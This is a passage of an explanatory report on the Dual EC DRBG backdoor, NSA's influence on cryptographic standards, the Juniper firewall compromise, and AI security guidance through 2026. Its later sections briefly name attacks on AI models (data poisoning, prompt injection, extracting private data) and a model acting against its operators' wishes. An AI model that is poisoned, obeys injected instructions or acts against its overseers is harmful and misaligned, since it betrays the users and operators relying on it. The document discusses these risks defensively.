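NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the press reports. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014). The final revision, published in June 2015, kept the other three generators.

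### Attacks on real software

An eavesdropper who knew d might still be unable to read anyone's traffic, because real programs might reveal too little of the generator's output. Checkoway and colleagues tested this on TLS, the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with "https". They did not have the d for NSA's points, so they replaced the points in four libraries with their own and attacked connections. OpenSSL's version of Dual EC had passed certification but contained a bug that stopped it from running, which the researchers had to fix first. The table gives their worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors.

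| Library | Dual EC the default? | Useful consecutive bytes visible | Time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | 31 to 60 | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 28 to 30 | 63 minutes to 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, repaired | No | 32 | About 1 second to 83 minutes or more |

Most of the variation comes from small programming decisions. The opening messages of a TLS connection include a 28-byte random number. An attacker who sees only those 28 bytes is missing four of the 32 bytes of r, and has about 2^31 points to try instead of 2^15. The C version of BSAFE drew another public number from the generator just before this one, so the attacker saw a complete block. OpenSSL mixed in extra input, and the attack time depended on how much of it the attacker could guess. None of the attacks in the table needed the 2007 revision,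 though those on OpenSSL nearly did.

A spy agency could run such attacks on a large scale. The attacker can record traffic and decrypt it later, and breaking one connection to a server can expose later ones. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that about a thousand processors would bring most of the attack times under a minute. In May 2014, a month after the TLS researchers published their results, Richard George, a former technical director of NSA's defensive side, said that nobody had met a challenge to generate new points and recover the state in real life.

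The researchers also noticed a 2008 proposal called Extended Random, which would have made computers using TLS send longer random numbers in public. The Department of Defense had requested and paid for it, and an NSA employee was one of its two authors. Where only 28 bytes of the generator's output were visible, it would have cut the work of attacking Dual EC from 2^31 to 2^15. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014), a page on a website that researchers named after the NSA programme, says that NSA may have wrongly believed the change would improve security, or may have wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. The proposal never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option, which was switched off in the version the researchers tested.

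### Juniper's firewalls

The clearest evidence of harm involves a different Q. Juniper Networks, a Californian company, sold NetScreen firewalls to banks, telephone companies and the US military. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' software. After the Snowden reports, it told customers they were safe because ScreenOS used Juniper's own Q instead of NSA's and passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the patterns an attacker needs.

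On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) compared dozens of versions of the software and found that in 2012 an intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's source code, along with a value used in a self-test. Juniper then shipped the intruder's Q to customers for more than three years. Anyone who knew the matching d could read VPN traffic without accessing the firewall, and the output looked as random as before.

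The second generator should have prevented this, but it never ran. Two parts of the program shared a counter. One part set it to 32, so the other, which was supposed to run the second generator until the counter passed 31, stopped immediately. Customers' firewalls therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The 2008 release had also lengthened a public random number from 20 bytes to 32, and an attack needs at least 26. The researchers bought a NetScreen firewall, replaced its Q with their own, and decrypted VPN connections using only the recorded traffic of each one.

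The firewalls were already vulnerable in 2008 to anyone who knew the secret number d for Juniper's original Q. Nobody outside the company knows whether such a person existed, because Juniper has never explained how it chose that point. The intruder did not need NSA's secret either, and only had to replace Juniper's Q with a point whose d the intruder knew. Adding an equivalent backdoor to software without one would have taken much larger changes, with a greater risk of discovery. Juniper first restored its old Q, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

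Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that Juniper made the 2008 decision because the Department of Defense insisted on Dual EC as a condition of some future contracts. Its sources were a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor but added the algorithm to satisfy a large customer. Bloomberg also reports that Juniper's investigators blamed the 2012 change on APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. This account relies on unnamed people and an internal document, and it dates a second backdoor to 2014, although the software already contained it by April 2013. China's foreign ministry objected to attributing attacks without conclusive evidence. The US government has published no assessment of who was responsible, according to CyberScoop.

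The damage is also unknown. Juniper said in December 2015 that it had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws (Fortune, 2015), but it warned that customers could not tell whether someone had decrypted their traffic. NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that a "lessons learned" report existed, but later said it could not find the report.

### Did NSA hold the key?

The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points P and Q could have kept a trapdoor, d. Documents NIST later released show that NSA supplied the algorithm, and the standard did not explain where the points came from. This does not prove that NSA kept d, let alone used it to read anyone's messages. Nobody outside NSA has found d or produced a message decrypted with it.

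The circumstantial evidence is strong, however. If Johnson's email was right, someone at NSA knew the secret at least briefly, when generating Q. NSA also blocked a way of choosing Q that would have removed the suspicion, and it reportedly paid to have the algorithm used. Newspapers reported in 2013 that NSA's own memos appeared to confirm the rest, though they described those memos without publishing all of them.

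George said in 2014 that NSA wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to use different points. This innocent explanation would explain why NSA wanted its points in the standard, but it does not explain the $10 million and fits badly with the certification rule. It is also compatible with a trapdoor, because NSA could have considered the generator safe for American use if it believed that only it had d.

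Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, wrote in early 2015 that the agency should have dropped its support once researchers had found the potential trapdoor. He did not say how NSA had generated the points. The mathematician Peter Woit (2015) argued that either NSA had chosen them honestly and for some reason would not say so, or there was a backdoor. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* records an NSA spokesperson's later statement that Wertheimer had retired before submitting the article, so his expression of regret was not official. NSA declined to comment to Reuters in 2013 and to Bloomberg in 2021. This is weak evidence, because NSA might refuse to discuss classified work whether or not there was a backdoor. Taking all the evidence together, however, it is much more likely than not that NSA held the secret value d.

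### What made the abuse possible

An outsider looking at the points P and Q in 2006 could not tell whether their unexplained values hid a weakness or, like the unexplained tables in DES, a strength. A published method for generating them would have helped only if it left the designer little freedom. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) studies an attacker who knows of a weakness in some curves and wants a standard to include one. How hard it is to find a suitable curve depends on what the public demands before accepting one, so a loose demand for an explanation can still leave a saboteur free to choose a weak curve.

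The expertise on Dual EC came from a single source. In a draft of the section on its security, Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" or another specialist to check the text because it had reached "the limit of my competence", and a little further on wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here". A buyer who saw Dual EC in the NIST, ANSI and ISO standards could easily have assumed that three bodies had endorsed it separately, but all three standards drew on the same text.

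People could use Dual EC without understanding it or knowing it was there. Former employees told Menn that RSA's business managers handled the contract. Programmers who bought BSAFE got Dual EC by default. Juniper's engineers did understand the risk, but NIST's approval and a customer's demand outweighed it. OpenSSL added the algorithm because a sponsor asked for it, and Steve Marquess, who managed the project, wrote in 2013 that he "didn't think anyone would be stupid enough to actually use it".

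## Reforms and lasting distrust after 2013

In August 2013 President Obama appointed a five-member group, the President's Review Group, to review US surveillance, and that December it delivered 46 recommendations. The group wanted NSA to concentrate on foreign intelligence. It recommended making the agency's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Department of Defense, and having someone other than the NSA director lead Cyber Command. The group's reason was that NSA's intelligence and defensive missions conflicted.

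In Recommendation 29, the Group said that the government should "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards" and should not weaken commercial software. It added that it knew of no vulnerability created by the US government in widely sold software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. Emptywheel's *The NSA Review Group's Non-Denial Denial on Encryption* criticized this statement, which is worded narrowly enough to allow for a trapdoor that only NSA could open. The statement was probably also wrong, though the Group had no way to know this. Juniper had reportedly added Dual_EC_DRBG to its firewalls because the Department of Defense insisted, and an intruder had already planted a point of their own in that code.

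Obama left both the defensive arm and Cyber Command under the NSA director, and no public order made Recommendation 29 binding on NSA. In 2016 the agency moved in the opposite direction and merged its defensive and signals intelligence directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Its director, Michael Rogers, argued that the two sides needed each other's skills and that NSA had built walls of granite between them. But the merger also meant that companies reporting flaws to NSA's defenders were dealing with the directorate that broke into networks.

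In October 2019 Paul Nakasone, the next director, partly reversed the merger by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate. It had a public head, Anne Neuberger, and began to publish far more unclassified advice. Three months later NSA for the first time publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. The new directorate gave companies a clearer point of contact, but it still answered to the NSA director and so was no more independent of the intelligence side.

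### NIST's new rules

NIST had to explain how it had come to approve Dual_EC_DRBG. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) found that its staff had looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm, and had found none. They had not asked whether someone could have done so, and the answer to that question was yes. Despite the disputes of the 1990s, NIST had not expected NSA to act as an adversary.

NIST's director asked an outside advisory committee to review the agency's procedures, and the committee convened a panel of experts. In July 2014, the committee advised that NIST could consult NSA but had to be able to judge NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST issued new rules in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment.

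These rules require the specification of any new algorithm to include a design rationale and the origin of its constants (NIST 2016). This would have forced someone to explain the tables in DES and the points in Dual_EC_DRBG, or to refuse openly. NIST must also credit NSA for any algorithm that NSA employees designed, answer public comments, and give reasons for every substantive change to a draft. The public gets at least 90 days to comment on a new federal standard, but the minimum is only 30 days for a Special Publication, the type of document that contained Dual_EC_DRBG.

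The public must still take much of NSA's role in NIST standards on trust. Technical staff from the two agencies meet every month, and the rules do not require these meetings to be open to the public. The law requires NIST to consult NSA and keeps the names of some NSA staff secret. If NSA submits a classified comment that changes a standard, NIST promises only to make "every effort to provide a meaningful summary". Civil society groups had asked for a public account of NSA's part in each standard and of every change made at its request. NIST agreed only to acknowledge contributions that it decides "significantly affect" a standard.

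NIST also promises not to "knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties". It could have kept that promise in 2006, because its staff did not know what they were approving. The rule on constants is a much better safeguard, since outsiders can check whether NIST has followed it.

### Britain's NCSC

The British government chose to keep its cyber defenders inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, but make them more visible. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in October 2016 with a London office and a chief executive, Ciaran Martin, who spoke to the press. It gave businesses one place to go for help, replacing a confusing group of bodies that included CESG (GCHQ's information security arm) and CERT-UK (which handled cyber incidents).

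The government placed the centre under GCHQ mainly because experts were scarce and the centre needed quick access to intelligence about attackers, the usual reasons for a joint agency. Other countries had accepted the drawbacks of separation. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office but has been separate from that service since 1991. France's agency, ANSSI, is also separate from the intelligence services.

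Critics of the British arrangement had a concrete example to cite. In January 2016 Steven Murdoch of University College London pointed out that CESG was promoting an encryption system for phone calls in which the network operator held a master key. Anyone with that key could decrypt past and future calls. GCHQ rejected the criticism, and some employers do need to recover their staff's calls, but this was a strange design to recommend for general use.

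In November 2018 Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, suggested that messaging companies could silently add a government listener to an encrypted chat. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among those that objected. Levy and Robinson had made their proposal openly and invited debate, which NSA had not done with Dual_EC_DRBG. But the senior engineer of the body that advised the public on security was still helping to design a way to bypass that security, and he would have had less reason to do so if the body had been separate from GCHQ.

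### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with very little computing power, such as radio tags. In 2014 the US delegation proposed adding them to an ISO standard. The NSA said the aim was to let the Department of Defense buy secure equipment on the commercial market. Two of the ciphers' NSA designers became editors of the draft, so they handled the objections to it.

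Both ciphers repeat a simple round many times, as DES does. Cryptographers usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds, and the share of rounds they cannot yet break is called the security margin. NSA had not explained which attacks it had tried or how it had chosen the number of rounds. When delegates asked, one designer replied that providing a rationale was not the designers' job. NSA published a "design rationale" in 2017, but its security section mostly cited research by outsiders. NSA put the margin at more than 25% for every version.

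ISO's experts tried to reproduce this from NSA's own figures. One version of Simon, with a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, has 68 rounds. According to NSA, the best single pattern an attacker could follow stopped being useful at 37 rounds, and combining patterns might extend this by 50% at worst. An attacker can usually gain about one more round at each end:

37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds

This leaves 10.5 of the 68 rounds, a margin of 15%. The NSA then said that 50% had been a deliberate overestimate and changed it to 25%, which raises the margin to 29%. It did not show how it arrived at either estimate.

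In October 2017 delegates asked whether NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. NSA did attest in writing that it knew of no technique that would allow anyone to "exploit" the ciphers. This assurance covers less than the delegates had asked about, because an attack on 50 of 68 rounds doesn't allow anyone to exploit the full cipher, but it does show how much security margin is left.

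The draft needed broad agreement, and a two-thirds majority could be enough. In early 2017, 15 countries voted for it, 8 voted against and 26 abstained, so it fell short with 65% of the votes cast. The editors then removed every version with a block shorter than 128 bits. The next ballot, 15 to 7, passed the threshold, but participants at the meeting decided that serious objections remained and called another, which went 14 to 8. In April 2018, 8 of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained.

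The working group said that it was not judging the ciphers' security. Techdirt's *NSA-Developed Crypto Technology No Longer Trusted For Use In Global Standards* reports that Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, had supported them because nobody had broken them, but admitted that Dual_EC_DRBG had damaged trust in US government participants. Some delegates recall an NSA expert telling them that the agency had apologised for Dual_EC_DRBG and that it was time to move on. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO nevertheless published separate standards for using both ciphers in radio tags in November 2018.

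### Post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that protect most web traffic, and spies can record traffic now to decrypt later. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, in an open process much like the AES contest. In August 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM, a revised version of the entry Kyber. ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

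To set up a connection with ML-KEM, a browser creates a pair of keys and sends the public one, which takes 1,184 bytes in the most widely used size. The server uses it to produce a shared secret and sends the secret back in encrypted form. The browser recovers the secret with its private key. In a hybrid, the two computers also carry out an elliptic-curve exchange, which can add as little as 32 bytes in each direction. They derive the final key from both secrets, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods.

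Daniel Bernstein, who helped trace the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, has been the most persistent critic of NIST and NSA in this field. He also has a stake in the outcome, because he designed the elliptic curve in the most popular hybrid and co-designed a lattice system that lost to Kyber. *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026), on his blog, lists earlier posts, including one about a 2022 lawsuit for records of NSA's role in NIST's project and several from 2023 attacking NIST's security estimate for Kyber-512, the smallest version.

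The argument about Kyber-512 is over how much work an attack would take. Each step requires calculation and memory access, and the work for the two should be added. Bernstein says that NIST in effect multiplied them. If the two amounts were 1,000 and 1,000,000 units, the sum would be about a million and the product a billion. NIST denies making an error, and Dustin Moody, who leads its project, said that reasonable experts could disagree. The dispute has limited practical importance, because browsers mostly use the middle size of Kyber and the NSA requires the largest.

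Bernstein's broader doubts apply to ML-KEM at every size. In June 2026 he wrote on cr.yp.to (2026) that no expert would now rely on "ideal lattices", a highly structured kind of lattice, for security, although influential papers had based their reassuring proofs on them. ML-KEM uses a related but less structured kind, so this weakens one argument for trusting it but does not provide an attack.

### New algorithms alone or with the old

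NSA wants suppliers of national security systems to offer ML-KEM on its own rather than in a hybrid with an older algorithm. In June 2024 one of its staff wrote that "we do not anticipate supporting hybrid" in those systems. NSA and Britain's NCSC argue that hybrids make software more complicated and that users will eventually have to migrate a second time to remove the older algorithm. The German and French agencies, which have no intelligence mission, have recommended hybrids. This fits the suspicion that intelligence work shapes advice, but NSA also has an obvious interest in buying simpler equipment.

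Bernstein (cr.yp.to, 2025) compared the older layer to a seatbelt. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare protected tens of millions of connections with a hybrid of elliptic curves and a new algorithm called SIKE. Researchers broke SIKE on an ordinary computer in 2022, and only the elliptic-curve layer kept those connections safe. Programmers also make mistakes with new algorithms, and the reference software for Kyber needed several security patches in 2023 and 2024. Bernstein pointed out that NSA uses two independent layers of encryption for some of its own data. Those layers guard mainly against faulty products, which are also a risk in this case.

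He does not claim to have found a backdoor in ML-KEM. In *NSA up to their old tricks*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Williams (2025) credited Sophie Schmieg of Google with showing convincingly that there is none. The standard has no fixed points like those in Dual_EC_DRBG, because each user's software generates the main public numbers afresh from a random seed. But Williams added that Schmieg assumed NSA would not use weak cryptography itself, a poor assumption given NSA's support for DES. In a reply, also titled *NSA up to their old tricks*, Salz (2025) answered the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG by saying that the new algorithms had come from an open global competition. But Salz had opposed the standalone proposal that April, preferring to stay with hybrids for the time being.

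That proposal was under consideration at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the mostly volunteer body that writes the internet's protocols. The chairs of its working groups decide whether there is "rough consensus" rather than holding votes. In March 2025 the group responsible for TLS adopted a hybrid draft without objection. When the chairs asked about a standalone draft in April, Bernstein counted 22 people in favour, two of them conditionally, and 7 against. The supporters included one person each from NSA and GCHQ, as well as engineers from Google, Mozilla and Microsoft. Without the two agency employees, the count would still have been 20 to 7. Bernstein's argument about money is stronger. A Cisco employee had said that the company would implement standalone ML-KEM because customers were willing to buy it.

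The chairs declared consensus to adopt the draft, and Bernstein appealed. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, argued among other things that the draft violated the IETF's policy of working against mass surveillance, adopted in 2014 in response to Snowden's disclosures. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which hears such appeals, rejected the latest one in June 2026. Supporters said the critics were exaggerating the importance of publication. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, described publication as giving people who chose standalone ML-KEM a stable specification.

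The objectors slowed the draft down. After the first final call for comments, in late 2025, the chairs wrote in the IETF's *WG Last Call* thread that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is". They declared rough consensus in July 2026, after two more calls. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had reached this figure, they declined to release further analysis. Ivezic, a consultant, thinks the decision to publish is defensible but the secrecy about the count was a mistake. That seems right, especially since the dispute was about whether insiders had captured the process.

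The IETF published the hybrid specification in August 2026 and recommends its most popular version for general use. By the autumn it had also approved the standalone draft, which was waiting for final editing. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) labels the standalone options "N", meaning the IETF has made no statement about their suitability. The IETF approved a similar document for standalone post-quantum signatures in July. The risk there is smaller because an attacker who learns to forge signatures next year cannot use them to read traffic recorded this year.

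### Effects on the standards

Distrust clearly improved NIST's rules, and it improved the standalone TLS draft in at least one respect. Jacob Appelbaum, a privacy researcher, noticed that ML-KEM reveals raw output from one computer's random number generator to the other computer. The final draft warns about this and cites the 2014 research on attacking Dual_EC_DRBG. The delay did little harm, because software makers had already implemented standalone ML-KEM and its code numbers were in the public registry. The argument also did not delay protection for ordinary users. By October 2025, almost half of the browser connections that Cloudflare saw used post-quantum encryption, nearly all of it hybrid.

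Simon and Speck are a harder case, because the delegates may well have rejected sound designs. Nobody had broken either full cipher when ISO dropped them. But ISO already had other ciphers for small devices, and in 2023 NIST chose another, Ascon, through an open contest. NSA could also have answered the delegates' questions. It is sensible to demand reasons from any cipher designer, and the delegates' decision would have been harder to defend if they had rejected a fully explained design because of its origin.

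The case for hybrids holds even if NSA is honest, because it can still be wrong about a young algorithm and the extra layer adds little overhead. In *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), Latacora suspects that weaknesses recently found by AI companies affect common elliptic curves. If so, the older elliptic-curve layer would fail first, and hybrid users would still have ML-KEM.

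## From cyber advice to AI advice, 2023 to 2025

NSA began advising on AI security in earnest in the autumn of 2023, ten years after the Snowden reports. On 28 September Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced an AI Security Center to bring together the agency's existing work in the field. According to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), the centre was to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for national security bodies and the defence industry. The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* places it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of NSA that works with private companies.

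Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker can make a model learn the wrong thing by slipping false examples into its training data (data poisoning), do the wrong thing through prompt injection, or reveal private data by asking carefully chosen questions. Read literally, the definition also covers a model that does the wrong thing without an attacker, but the centre's publications have dealt mostly with attackers.

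Nakasone, as quoted by MeriTalk, listed "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" before writing guidelines among the centre's tasks. He also wanted to stop foreigners from stealing American AI, and warned that the US lead "should not be taken for granted". These concerns gave NSA a good reason to help US companies protect their models, and perhaps less reason to publish advice that would slow those companies down.

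### Four joint documents

Over the next two years or so, the agencies published four main pieces of joint advice on AI: NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical systems, such as a dam's gates or a city's traffic lights. In January 2024, Australia's ACSC also published a guide for organisations that use AI.

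| Document | Led by | Other signatories | Intended readers | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | NCSC (UK), with CISA | NSA, the FBI and 19 bodies from 16 other countries | Companies that build AI systems, including on other companies' models | Joint advice on the whole life of an AI system |
| Deploying AI, April 2024 | NSA's AI Security Center | CISA, the FBI and the cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that run other companies' models on their own equipment | Detailed protection for model weights |
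| Data security, May 2025 | NSA's AI Security Center | The same bodies except Canada's | Organisations that use AI, especially in defence, government and critical infrastructure | Signing and tracing of training data |
| Operational technology, December 2025 | CISA and Australia's ACSC | NSA, the FBI and the cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand, the UK, Germany and the Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | AI that can affect physical equipment |

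The British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, and the NCSC published its guidelines on 27 November. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories ranging from the purely defensive French and German agencies to South Korea's National Intelligence Service. China and India signed the summit's declaration but not the guidelines.

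The NCSC divided its advice into four stages of a system's life. In secure design, developers work out who might attack the system and whether the task needs AI. In secure development, they check where their models, data and software came from and keep records of them. In secure deployment, they protect the model from theft and tampering, test its security before release and plan for incidents. In secure operation and maintenance, they monitor the system's inputs and behaviour, issue updates and share what they learn.

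Much of this is ordinary software security. The more important choice was to make the supplier of an AI component responsible for the security of customers further along the chain, because customers usually cannot see enough to judge the risks. Two and a half years before the joint guidance on AI agents, the NCSC also told developers to restrict the actions an AI component could trigger, such as changing files.

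NSA's 2024 document expanded on the deployment and operation stages. It was meant for organisations with a lot to lose, mainly defence companies and the owners of national security systems (NSA, 2024). It did not apply to firms that only used an AI service run by someone else.

Its most distinctive part concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. NSA recommended that organisations keep the weights in a separate, heavily restricted part of the network and let no employee reach them alone. It also recommended protection against "emanation or side channel techniques", which recover data from a machine's radio emissions, power use or timing. Signals intelligence agencies have long used such techniques themselves, so their intelligence work probably did improve the advice in this case.

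The 2025 document on data relies on digital signatures, which show who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. NSA wanted organisations to sign their original training data and every later revision, using algorithms that resist quantum computers. This included data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. But a signature cannot show that the data was clean when somebody signed it. For models trained on text from the open web, NSA could only suggest checking the data as far as possible and asking suppliers to certify that it contained nothing known to be compromised.

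The advice on operational technology covers failures without an attacker in the most detail. A model can become less accurate as a factory changes its processes. False alarms can distract the people in the control room, and people who rely on AI can forget how to run the equipment by hand. CISA and its partners called these safety risks, but they defined "safety" as functional safety, an engineering term for preventing physical harm to people and property. This definition would cover a water plant that poisoned its customers but not a billing system that overcharged one ethnic group.

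### From guidelines to a European Standard

The 2023 guidelines had the most influence on later rules, because the British government turned them into a standard in two years. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted a voluntary code based on the guidelines and asked for public comments between May and August 2024. It published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025 and sent it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). DSIT had chosen ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and it usually works fast.

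ETSI issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards organisations then reviewed and approved it as a full European Standard, which CADE says gave it a stronger status. The European Standard, EN 304 223, is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and dates from 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

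In the guidelines, the NCSC described good practice in the form "you apply least privilege principles", without ranking its advice. DSIT sorted the provisions using two verbs common in technical standards, "shall" for requirements that anyone claiming to follow the text has to meet and "should" for recommendations. ETSI kept DSIT's choice of verb in every case in the table.

| Subject | Guidelines, 2023 | European Standard, 2025 | Verb |
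|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other systems | Apply least privilege; restrict the actions AI can trigger, with fail-safes if necessary | Grant only the permissions the function needs, and assess their risk | Shall |
| Advice to users | Highlight "limitations and potential failure modes" | The same phrase | Shall |
| Testing before release | Test security; safety and fairness tests are needed but "out of scope" | Test security | Shall |
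| Digital fingerprints of model files | Calculate and share them | Release them for components that others receive | Shall |
| Records of data sources, guardrails and failure modes | Include them in the documentation | Almost the same list | Should |
| Recovery after an attack | Be able to restore a known good state | The same aim | Should |
| Outputs that people can interpret | A factor in choosing a model | Design the system so that people can easily assess its outputs | Should |
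| Changes in behaviour | Measure outputs and performance | Analyse logs and monitor performance | Should |

Of the standard's 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". The requirements mostly cover inventories, risk assessments, training, access controls and incident plans, which an auditor can check from documents. The principle on human oversight is weaker, because four of its five provisions are recommendations. The fifth requires the company to build technical measures that support human oversight, but only where that oversight is a risk control.

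The European Standard differs very little from the code. It still contains a reference to "the voluntary Code", a phrase that makes sense only in the British document. ETSI did add notes on how its categories of company correspond to those in the EU's AI Act, which will make it easier for lawyers and regulators to use the Standard and the Act together.

A company that finds the same rule in the guidelines, the code and the standard could easily count three separate endorsements, as buyers could with Dual_EC_DRBG. The shared origin is much less worrying here because the provisions are in plain language, with no unexplained numbers that could hide a trapdoor, and DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains many of the changes to the draft. Any reader can also see that DSIT made a mistake. It wrote that it had strengthened the provision on continuous monitoring from "should"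 to "shall", but the published code and the standard both have "should". A mistake like this can weaken a rule for everyone who adopts it later.

### Who took part in the drafting

The NCSC thanked 17 organisations for contributing to the guidelines. Eleven were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and the other six were universities, research institutes and think tanks. The list includes no civil liberties or consumer groups, trade unions or data protection regulators. It also includes no hospitals, banks or power companies, though the results affect such organisations. The NCSC may have consulted others informally, but it did not name any.

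NIST signed none of the four joint documents on AI security, although the agencies cite its work throughout. NSA and CISA signed for the United States. This broke no rule, because guidance is not a federal standard, but Congress had put NIST in charge of civilian standards in 1987 partly to limit NSA's influence.

DSIT's consultation was open to anyone and received 123 responses. About two thirds came from organisations, many of them trade or membership bodies. Among the individuals, 44% worked in cybersecurity or IT and 20% were academics. DSIT gave no figure for civil society groups. It consulted the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, but removed a draft provision on data protection after respondents objected that such rules did not belong there.

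Broader participation might have changed the rules on logging. The NCSC had advised companies to record users' prompts "in line with privacy and data protection requirements". The European Standard requires companies that run AI systems to log what users do. That provision omits the NCSC's condition, although ETSI mentions data protection duties elsewhere. A privacy group would probably have asked how long companies may keep these logs and who may read them.

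### From safety to security

The cyber agencies had separated security from safety before any government renamed an AI safety institute. In November 2023 the NCSC called security a precondition of safety, but left tests for safety and fairness to others. DSIT did the same in January 2025, explaining that other parts of government were working on AI safety. This division is reasonable if someone does the safety work. In the foreword to DSIT's response, the minister promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI systems and a stronger role for the UK's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body that tests AI models.

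Two weeks later, on 14 February, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The UK government also announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. According to eWeek, the institute's partners would include the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the NCSC and the wider national security community.

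Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly left out. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work had never centred on them and that the department dealt with them elsewhere, including through its Fairness Innovation Challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. Fortune (2025) objected that the original remit had included bias and misinformation as well as the loss of human control over AI. Hogarth was right about most of the institute's early testing, which concentrated on chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous action and the strength of models' safeguards. But the founders had promised something broader, and a grant competition like the Fairness Innovation Challenge is a poor substitute for a body that tests models.

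The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected more to the new partners. It saw the government turning towards the use of frontier models in defence, where their security flaws could threaten national security. A testing body that works closely with the armed forces may find it harder to report that a model the forces want is unfit for use.

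The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented this as a break with censorship and regulation, which he said had held back innovators. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and its work on hacking, biological and chemical risks. It also took on looking for backdoors in foreign AI and resisting foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome. In July the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. NSA had used that framework two months earlier to organise its advice on data.

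Critics also feared that loss of control would get less attention. The fear was understandable, since neither government's main examples of security risks included a model acting against its operators' wishes. But AISI continued to study the problem under its new name. Ordinary security measures such as tight permissions and good logs also help, because they limit the damage whether an attacker has taken over a model or the model misbehaves by itself. These measures do very little about bias. A company's hiring software could meet every requirement in the ETSI standard and still reject people because of their race.

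## The 2026 guidance on AI agents

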